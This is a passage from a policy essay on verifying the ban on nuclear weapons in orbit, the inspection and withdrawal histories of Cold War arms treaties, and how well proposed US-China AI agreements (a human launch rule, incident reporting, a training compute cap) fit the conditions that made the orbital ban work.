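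The country that built the bomb could make the search harder. A uranium warhead may emit less than a hundredth as many neutrons as a plutonium one. Shielding would block some of the neutrons, though it would add weight. The suspect satellite could also move away, or its owner could treat the close approach as a threat. Lewis and Stein discuss whether the United States should try to seize Sputnik-S with the X-37, a small robotic spaceplane, but the warhead might be set to explode if anyone interfered with it.

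Satellites without nuclear weapons can also carry nuclear material. The Soviet Union put more than 30 small reactors in orbit to power radar satellites, and Article IV allowed them. Secure World Foundation, a space security group, says the difficulty of telling weapons from legitimate power sources is one of the main problems for any inspection scheme.

Detection is far easier before launch. Two metres from a warhead, the same detector would catch about 8,000 neutrons a second, a quarter of a million times as many as at one kilometre. An inspector could take the measurement from outside the rocket's closed nose cone, which would keep any camera aboard hidden, the American worry in 1962. Some secrets would still be at risk, because radiation readings can reveal how a legal reactor works and the inspector would need to visit a military launch site. Intelligence services may learn more from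 the site itself, because warheads travel with guards, special vehicles and people trained to handle them.

Secure World Foundation and two other institutes, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Council on Strategic Risks, have been working on these problems with officials and scientists. Their first report of 2026, the Geneva Centre's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, came out of a meeting in May. The institutes advised against renegotiating the treaty and preferred several layers of checking, in which governments would combine their own intelligence with commercial tracking data, inspections and radiation measurements.

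The three institutes published a second report on 23 November, the day the Sputnik-S story appeared. According to Cotterell, it concludes that verification is "feasible" though difficult, and that governments should pursue it even if progress is slow. It suggests that countries jointly test ways of detecting a nuclear weapon in orbit, agree on how to handle disputed evidence and invite one another to inspect payloads before launch.

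"Feasible" here means that the physics permits it and governments could arrange it, not that anyone can do it now. Lapointe notes that researchers have made promising proposals but that no established method exists. Joint tests would be the easiest to begin, because no state would have to accuse another or give access to a secret satellite. Agreeing how to handle evidence may matter more, because most governments have no way to judge who is right if American intelligence officers say that a satellite is armed and Russian diplomats deny it. Invited inspections would work best for states with nothing to hide, and a state could invite inspectors to nine launches and keep them away from the tenth. Over time, though, if other states routinely invited inspectors, a refusal would raise suspicion.

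All of this depends on consent. Cotterell suggests that the United States, Russia and China could discuss the subject in the three-way talks on nuclear risk that their leaders agreed to in November 2026.

### If Sputnik-S goes up

A confirmed nuclear weapon in orbit would show that an agreement without an enforcer can fail once a party decides the forbidden weapon is worth having. That failure would have surprised few of the people who made the ban. When General Wheeler defended the treaty in 1967, he did not claim that it could prevent Soviet cheating.

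A violation would also fit the view that the ban held mainly because the weapon had little value, since the ban would have broken soon after the weapon became useful. But in the same years, New START expired, relations between Russia and the West collapsed, and Moscow had fewer penalties left to fear because it was already under heavy sanctions. Anyone who thinks legal norms or fear of a response upheld the ban could attribute the violation to those changes instead.

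The launch would not show that an international authority would have prevented it. Russia would have had to consent to the authority's creation, and the authority would then have had to punish a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. Inspectors at launch sites could have given earlier and more believable warning, which would have been valuable, but they could not have forced Russia to stop. A violation in 2026 would also not erase the benefits of six decades of restraint. During the worst years of the Cold War, neither superpower had to build a fleet of armed satellites to match the other's.

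We would learn more about such agreements from the response to a violation than from the launch itself. Arming in return, the penalty in the repeated game, would have little force here, because the United States depends on satellites more than Russia does and would gain little from its own satellite-killing bomb, so Washington would need other penalties. German officers have proposed weapons that could neutralise a satellite, but according to Meduza, US intelligence believes there is virtually no effective way to counter a nuclear-armed one once it is in orbit. China might have more influence over Russia than any NATO member, because Russia has come to depend on Chinese trade and China has many satellites of its own in low orbit that a nuclear explosion there would damage too. If Russia broke the ban but the United States and China kept to it, the ban would still limit two of the three powers.

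If January 2027 passes without a launch, that will prove very little. The intelligence may have been wrong, the satellite may have had technical problems, or the publicity may have persuaded Moscow to wait. If Russia does launch an unregistered military satellite to a similar orbit, other governments may be unable to tell whether it carries a bomb. Each would then have to decide how to respond based on its own intelligence and how much it trusts other countries' claims.

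## What do other nuclear agreements show about inspection and withdrawal?

The orbital ban had no inspectors. But by the summer of 1988, American officers were living beside a missile plant near the Ural Mountains and Soviet officers beside another in Utah, though neither government had accepted an authority above itself. The two rivals reached this arrangement through a series of separate agreements, most of which have since ended.

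| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | Access on the ground | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | No need to check | None | Still working six decades later |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means | None | Ran out in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | National technical means | None | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
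| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, data exchanges, inspections | Bases, destruction sites and the gates of one factory in each country | The United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | The same, plus data from missile tests | Twelve kinds of inspection | Ran out in 2009 |
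| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | The same | Up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it ran out in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No agreed method | None | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |

### Permission to watch

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive. Partly to save time, Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would remove the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. Neither side had promised to give anything up, so there was nothing to inspect, and both arsenals kept growing. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a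 damaged US ship.

The SALT I talks produced two agreements in 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land- and submarine-based missile launchers for five years. It did not limit warheads, and both sides went on fitting several to each missile. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two areas defended against missiles, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors in each. President Johnson had explained the reasoning for limiting defences in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. The nuclear policy specialist Perkovich quotes the letter in *No Losers*. Johnson argued that if either side built defences, the other would add missiles to get through them, and both would pay "colossal costs" for little extra security.

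Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment against them. In 1962 Moscow still held that spying from space violated its sovereignty. Ten years later it consented to American satellites in return for the same consent from Washington. The pledge did not require either side to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already assembled submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

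A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled complaints. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), a Washington research group, notes that the commission could not impose sanctions but kept the two governments talking when other diplomacy broke down. The commission's hardest case was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide interceptors. American satellites spotted the site in 1983. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and the commission could not settle the matter. The United States then refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the breach. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation, and later dismantled the radar.

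That episode is good evidence that a state can enforce a rule without a court, but the conditions were favourable. The radar was too big to hide and took years to build, and by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government badly wanted the next treaty.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most of Europe and Asia. NATO decided in 1979 to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the INF Treaty, the talks collapsed when the American missiles arrived and resumed in 1985 as part of a package with strategic weapons and missile defence. In February 1987 Moscow announced that it would accept a separate treaty on these missiles, and Gorbachev and President Reagan signed it in December. As in 1963,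 the two sides reached agreement within months once Moscow stopped tying the treaty to other issues.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspectors watched the destruction and checked the bases against lists the governments had exchanged. Making sure that neither country built more was harder. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, would go on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars.

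Each side could station up to 30 people outside one factory in the other country, around the clock, for up to 13 years, but American negotiators did not get inspectors inside the plant. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history, describes how the Americans at Votkinsk weighed and measured every railcar large enough to hold a banned missile and scanned the missile inside its canister. An SS-20 had two stages and an SS-25 had three, and the second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Eight times a year the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside. The United States no longer made a missile that anyone could confuse with a banned one, but for reciprocity it allowed Soviet inspectors at the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

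An inspector at the gate could check whether a banned missile was leaving without learning how the plant built the legal ones. This was a practical answer to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. It worked because a missile is too large to leave a factory unnoticed and inspectors could tell the two types apart with a few measurements.

START continued the gate monitoring at Votkinsk and added inspections of strategic bases. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, New START was the first treaty to verify the actual numbers. Satellites can't verify these numbers because the warheads sit under the missile's nose cone.

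### What happened during a New START inspection

In 2011 ten Russian inspectors visited the missile fields around Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. The base had 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. Under New START, each country could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight to other sites such as storage depots and test ranges.

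An inspection team flew to one of two agreed airports in the host country. Its members came from a list of up to 300 names that both governments already held, and the host could remove a name only for a few set reasons, such as a criminal conviction. Escorts examined the team's equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base the team would inspect, and within another hour the base had to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to hide one. The host then had 24 hours to get the team there.

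At the base, an escort handed over a written list of the missiles present and the number of warheads on each. The team leader chose one missile, the host opened it, and the inspectors counted the warheads. Covers hid the shape of each warhead but not how many there were. The inspectors could not use cameras or question anyone except their escorts. If something looked wrong, they could require the host to take a photograph for the report. The host paid for the inspectors' meals, lodging and transport within the country.

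Between inspections, the two sides exchanged data on their forces every six months and told each other when they moved missiles. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identification number, which inspectors could check. A Bilateral Consultative Commission met at least twice a year to deal with disputes, but like its predecessor it could not give orders.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose a country with 400 deployed missiles has secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. If inspectors choose missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 20 in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the country has cheated on 100, the chance is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. Inspection was therefore likely to expose cheating large enough to change the military balance, but it could miss cheating too small to do so. A government deciding whether to cheat also had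 to consider how embarrassing even a small discovery would be.

### How the treaties ended

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. His administration wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, to protect against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia was complying at the time. It called the decision "a mistake" but said it did not feel threatened. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force. In 2018 President Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past American defences and presented them as a response to the withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

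The INF Treaty ended after an accusation of cheating. Gate monitoring had stopped on schedule in May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so no inspectors were in place when Russia developed a new cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a missile with a banned range. Moscow denied it and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left in August. President Trump had also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned kind, so the United States might have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied. Perkovich suggests that Russia may also have come to think the treaty's balance had shifted against it.

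New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, and in February 2023 Putin announced he was suspending the treaty. He blamed Western support for Ukraine and said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The treaty has no article on suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. In response, it stopped sending its own data.

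Russia said it would stay within the limits, and had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence, even without inspectors, that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024. It could not rule out a small excess for part of the year, but did not consider this a threat to American security. Because both countries had so many warheads, losing inspectors did limited harm in the short run. The harm would have grown as Russia's last declaration, the starting point for American estimates, became more outdated.

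New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same. This would have been a pair of parallel declarations without inspectors, like those of 1963. Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but in August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russian officials blame Washington for the expiry. Perry World House attributes it mainly to the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough to face both Russia's arsenal and China's growing one.

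In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). At their November summit in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no talks on limits (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

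There had been an earlier gap, between START's expiry in December 2009 and New START's entry into force in February 2011. But the two governments were already negotiating New START when START expired, and they signed it four months later.

### Would the treaties have lasted longer without an exit?

All of these treaties let a party leave. Under the *New START Treaty*, each side could withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It had to give its reasons and three months' notice, but no one else had to accept those reasons. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice.

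A withdrawal clause makes a treaty less risky to sign. The Americans gave up a provision they wanted in the 1963 test ban to get such a clause, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Moscow letting foreign officers live beside its missile plants without the right to withdraw. The two governments have never tried a nuclear arms treaty without a withdrawal clause, which makes this difficult to prove but suggests that neither would have signed one.

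The right to withdraw harmed stability less than the number of defunct treaties suggests. Withdrawal ended two of them, and by the American account Russia had already broken one of those, the INF Treaty. The ABM Treaty is the only clear case of one party lawfully leaving while the other was complying. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them, and suggests that cheating is less risky for a government without opposition parties or a free press. If so, prohibiting withdrawal would mostly have led to more cheating. Announced withdrawal is better for the other side than secret violation, especially when the weapon takes a long time to build. The United States placed its first new interceptor in an Alaskan silo in July 2004, more than two years after it left the ABM Treaty.

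Expiry dates may have been the bigger weakness. A president had to decide to leave the ABM Treaty and take the blame, whereas New START simply expired. New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. After that, keeping the limits legally binding required a new treaty and the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. That support has become much harder to get. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and New START by 71 to 26, and Perkovich thinks polarisation now makes compromise with Russia or China nearly impossible for American politicians. The Outer Space Treaty has no expiry date, so its orbital ban has stayed in force without another vote.

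But the governments' interests had changed. The United States wanted missile defences in 2001 and more freedom to respond to China in 2026, and Russia wanted to punish the West over Ukraine. A stricter withdrawal clause would not have changed those aims.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons that included on-site inspection and a ban on research for hostile purposes. That November President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and endorsed the principles of the British draft. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed the inspections and the research ban while negotiating the final text. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it had little reason to fight over how to verify a treaty that required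 it to give up nothing more. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a large expansion of its own programme. It grew to 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if war seemed likely. Biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge and equipment serve civilian and military ends, so an institute could work on plague and tell visitors it was developing vaccines.

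Western governments had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention allows a state to take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Solid evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. Soviet documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying it to them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

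The Soviet Union's reasons for doing this are less clear, because Russia still keeps the main documents secret. American intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a hidden US programme, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says this may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. But Leitenberg, after interviewing former officials, concluded that the hints did not affect the decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, points to scientists seeking funding. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind, and researchers who wanted to introduce genetic engineering could get money by promising the army new weapons.

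### Why one unverified ban failed and the other held

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the orbital ban had inspectors or an authority to enforce it, and the same two powers shaped both within about five years. Low military value can't fully explain why the Soviet Union kept the orbital ban but broke the convention, because its biological weapons were also of doubtful use. The bombers that would have delivered them could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and Moscow already had thousands of nuclear warheads. It built the biological weapons anyway, because influential people wanted the programme and nobody outside could see it. If the Soviet Union could have put bombs in orbit just as secretly, some general or designer might have persuaded the leadership to do that too.

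Launches are public, so American trackers would have noticed a large force of armed satellites, whereas the development, production and storage that the convention prohibits can all take place indoors. The orbital ban also has a better record partly because it prohibits less. It covers only the last step, placing weapons in orbit, so Soviet engineers could build a part-orbit missile without breaking it. Soviet biologists could not continue their weapons work without breaking the convention.

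Inspectors would have made the Soviet biological programme harder to run, but they might not have stopped it. Perkovich notes that Russia has used chemical weapons in assassinations, although the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would put companies' trade secrets and US defensive research at risk without catching determined cheats.

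The United States could have retaliated against a Soviet bomb in orbit with one of its own, but it did not want biological weapons and did not resume making them after 1989. It instead used diplomatic pressure and later money. American and European aid to convert the civilian institutes got Western visitors into them. Talks on access to the three main military laboratories broke down in 1996, and they were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

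## How far does AI resemble a weapon in orbit?

Conditions favoured the orbital ban. In 1963 neither superpower thought a bomb in orbit was worth much, neither had put one there, and no other state could have done so. It was fairly clear what would count as a violation. One hidden bomb would not have upset the military balance, and a country that set off a nuclear explosion in space would have damaged its own satellites.

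These six conditions are only hypotheses, too tentative to serve as a checklist for AI agreements. They come from a single success, in 1963, and there is no way to test whether it would have happened if one of them had been missing. They also overlap. The two governments had time to agree before deployment partly because neither was in a hurry to deploy a weapon of so little use.

A wider comparison supports some of the conditions. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) review limits on weapons from papal bans on the crossbow to New START and conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet most governments have renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They also find that simple rules have generally held up better in war than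 complicated ones, and that agreements are easier when few countries have to join. They choose cases to illustrate these points and don't count every attempt, so their findings make the conditions more plausible but don't prove them.

### Three possible limits

Suppose the United States and China considered three AI agreements. The first, a launch rule, would bar any AI system from deciding to use a nuclear weapon. The second, incident notice, would require each government to tell the other about serious AI failures. The third, a training cap, would limit the training compute, or total number of arithmetic operations, used to train any one frontier AI model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

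| Condition | Launch rule | Incident notice | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value to each side | Mostly, since leaders want to keep the decision | Mostly, though reports cost some secrecy | No |
| No deployment yet | Yes for the decision, no for the advice behind it | Does not apply | Only for future models |
| Two capable states | Partly, since nine states have nuclear weapons | Yes, two can start alone | Partly, since others host chips and data centres |
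| Clear line | Clear at the moment of launch, blurred before it | Only if the parties agree what to report | Clear at first, but it ages quickly |
| Bearable cheating | Mostly | Yes | No, if a lead can be decisive |
| Harm shared by all | Yes | For some incidents | Disputed |

### Keeping the launch decision human

Few leaders want to let a machine make the most important decision they could ever face, so they would give up little by agreeing to keep nuclear launches under human control. But a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders may want retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for this reason, though it kept officers in the chain of command. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller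 describes automation as the ultimate way to make a threat of retaliation credible.

Secret cheating would bring little of that benefit, because an automatic system deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. A hidden system might respond faster, but it could also start a war over a false alarm. Cheating would therefore endanger both sides without giving the cheater a lasting advantage. The lack of advantage matters because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, an adversary probably could not observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system.

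The line between human and machine control of nuclear weapons is clear only at the final decision to launch. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in that decision, but no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to account. Commanders may have to choose from options that an algorithm wrote, with little time to question them, and people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own. A president who had two minutes to approve a recommendation would comply only with the wording of the rule, much as the Soviet part-orbit missile complied only with the wording of Article IV.

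A pact between Washington and Beijing would also leave out seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia. Shaw and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's description of the world's large arsenals as a single "doomsday machine" that any of several governments might set off. A pact between two countries could be a start, but it would not remove the danger.

### Telling a rival about accidents

Incident notification is a confidence-building measure, closer to the 1963 hotline than to the orbital ban. It forbids nothing, so the fact that AI is already in use is not an obstacle. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a similar arrangement for uncrewed vessels, inspired by the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

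An incident report could still reveal a security flaw, embarrass a leading company or show a rival what a model can do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a more demanding kind of warning, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but a useful one, because both sides could continue developing AI with less fear of surprise. A government that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to take part. Governments should find incident reports easier to accept than advance declarations, because they would not have to reveal what they were about to build.

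The word "serious" needs a definition before an incident occurs. Otherwise each government could decide after an embarrassing failure that the incident was not serious enough to report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* takes one proposal from work on nuclear and aviation safety, which is for developers to decide in advance which events they must report.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, compares AI risk to disease, an analogy that suits the reporting of AI incidents well. An outbreak can cross borders, so other countries benefit from early warning. Governments may still report late, as China did with the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. Even then, a government that received no report would be roughly where it was without an agreement, unless it had relaxed its own monitoring. But many AI failures would stay inside one country, and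 governments would have less reason to report them.

The launch rule and incident notice fit the conditions better than a cap partly because they require less of governments. The orbital ban fit them partly for the same reason. An agreement that requires little can still be worth having if it prevents an accident or an expensive competition, but its success is little evidence of whether the same governments would accept a more demanding one.

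### Why a training cap is harder

A training cap would require rivals to give up something they value. Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for both its economy and its wars. They expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would require American companies to comply. They also think China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing the leader.

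They cite China's conduct under trade agreements and Soviet conduct under arms treaties. The Soviet record is more mixed than they allow, because Moscow broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start but obeyed the orbital ban. But their argument about value doesn't require China to be unusually dishonest, because if frontier AI is as valuable as they think, Washington would be tempted to cheat too.

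In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue instead that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

A change to the earlier repeated game shows how restraint could be rational and still need that condition. The scores for a single year stay the same (3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual arming, 5 and 0 if only one side arms), but building the capped model now brings a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both sides with 0, whoever builds it. Racing alone then scores 5(1 − *p*) on average, so if the other side holds back, restraint scores higher once *p* is above 0.4. But if the other side races, racing is still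 better, because it scores 1 − *p* on average instead of 0.

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable. At *p* = 0.5, a government should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. At *p* = 0.1, it should race whatever it expects the other to do. The result also depends on how bad the disaster is. If the disaster were worth −10 to each side, far worse than losing the race, mutual restraint could be stable once *p* reaches about 0.13.

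Much of the disagreement about a cap therefore concerns how dangerous the technology is. A nuclear explosion in space would predictably damage satellites, as Starfish Prime had shown. Governments have no comparable agreement about the dangers of frontier AI. In the review of the nuclear analogy, researchers repeatedly contrast the lack of consensus on AI risks with the reaction to Hiroshima.

A cap would also be hard to set fairly. A cap near the level of the best American models could let China catch up while the United States stood still. If the United States kept restricting chip sales, Beijing might see the cap as a way to keep China behind. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work the review covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance.

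Frontier models are already in wide use, so only a limit on more powerful future models could come before deployment. The United States and China could start negotiations, but Daley notes that a working system would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

A fixed limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed for a given performance on an image recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a level of performance that needed the full permitted amount when the parties signed would need a sixteenth of it three years later and about a hundredth after five. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more computing power while they answer, without a new training run. The parties would have to revise the limit regularly, and each revision would reopen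 the argument about who benefits.

### Civilian technology in private hands

A nuclear bomb in orbit has no ordinary civilian use, but much the same AI software can sometimes plan deliveries or coordinate armed drones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and are both spread through the wider economy. These conditions make the trade-off between inspection and secrecy especially severe. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they call this the arms control "dead zone" and place AI inside it.

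Vaynman and Volpe also show that governments can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets were at first deployed in the same way. By the 1970s, the two superpowers had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could distinguish them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could similarly require distinct hardware or safety protocols for military AI. This would help most with the launch rule, because nuclear command systems are already fairly separate from civilian life. It would do little for a training cap, since one frontier model can serve both civilian and military users.

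*The Path of Most Resistance* makes a similar objection to treating advanced AI as a weapon. Past arms control relied on visible tests, quantities or use, but AI is more like an information technology, whose use an outsider can't easily see, so norms and regulation seem more likely than numerical limits.

Governments controlled the bombs and rockets of 1963, but companies build most frontier AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race between a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers. An agreement between governments would slow the companies only if each government enforced it at home, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires for private space activity. Shaw and colleagues doubt that governments still lead as they once did, and want AI laboratories involved early.

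Perry World House thinks private companies add uncertainty but could also make an agreement easier to write. Some of their testing practices and standards are already public, so diplomats could refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme. This helps with incident notice, which needs shared definitions more than access to secrets. It would help less with a cap, because a company's most valuable training methods are not public.

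### Copying and a decisive lead

A state that broke the orbital ban could later bring its satellite down, but a trained AI model is a file that can spread after a theft, a leak or a deliberate release. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a limit on training is much less effective once others have a copy. According to Lamberth and Scharre, open versions of two early OpenAI systems, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked online despite the company's attempts to restrict it. Daley therefore argues that monitors would have to detect a violation during training. If they found it only after somebody had copied the model, the warning would come too late to be useful.

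Late detection would be even worse if the first state to build a much stronger model gained a decisive lead. In the repeated game, a deal cannot last in that case, however patient the states are. Researchers disagree about whether AI could provide such a lead. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and that any lead will be too uncertain to encourage dramatic action. They support this assumption with the rapid progress of Chinese models despite export controls.

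James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A country could not realistically test a plan to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, and the rival could use decoys, act unpredictably or disconnect important systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion. But it could lose economic and conventional military power, which might be reason enough to reject a cap.

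A government's beliefs about a rival's AI may matter as much as the AI's actual capabilities. Mueller warns that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. In 1967, Wheeler could tell the Senate that Soviet cheating would not put the United States at an immediate disadvantage. An adviser would have much less evidence for giving a president the same assurance about a rival's secret frontier model.

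### Is AI changing too fast for an agreement?

Critics of AI agreements often argue that the technology will have changed before diplomats finish the text. In November 2026, Perry World House replied that this obstacle is real but frequently overstated. It argues that the pace that matters for reducing nuclear risks is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which they have to fit into their training, doctrine and routines. This is slow, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months.

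The reply is strongest for the launch rule, which applies to a military decision. But the commander of US nuclear forces said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was describing the use of AI to analyze large streams of data, not to decide on a launch, and officials who promote a new technology may exaggerate how much they rely on it. Still, the statement suggests that AI is changing the advice behind a decision sooner than the decision itself.

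Slow military adoption does little to help a cap on AI training, because companies can train and sell a more capable model before an army has worked out how to use the previous one.

### When should rivals agree?

The orbital ban came early enough that neither side had to remove a weapon it relied on. Lamberth and Scharre list other limits that came before wide deployment, including bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons on the seabed. They think states find it easier to give up weapons their armed forces have not yet integrated. But an early ban does not guarantee compliance. Their list also includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

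An early rule can also miss the way a technology develops. Before the First World War, governments banned only poison gas delivered in projectiles, so the wording allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people, whatever their power. A launch rule could do the same by naming the decision that must stay with a person. A training cap would be more vulnerable to new methods because it depends on a technical measurement.

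Justin Canfil studies why states usually wait. Perry World House cites Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026) when discussing states' wish to keep their options open while a technology is new. A related paper, Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, attributes much of the delay to secrecy. The leading state hides its work so that rivals can't copy it, but rivals hide theirs too, so the leader can't tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader is caught in a competition it can't win.

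Controlling a technology early appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. Canfil argues this with a formal model and supports it with two cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on early agreements since 1850.

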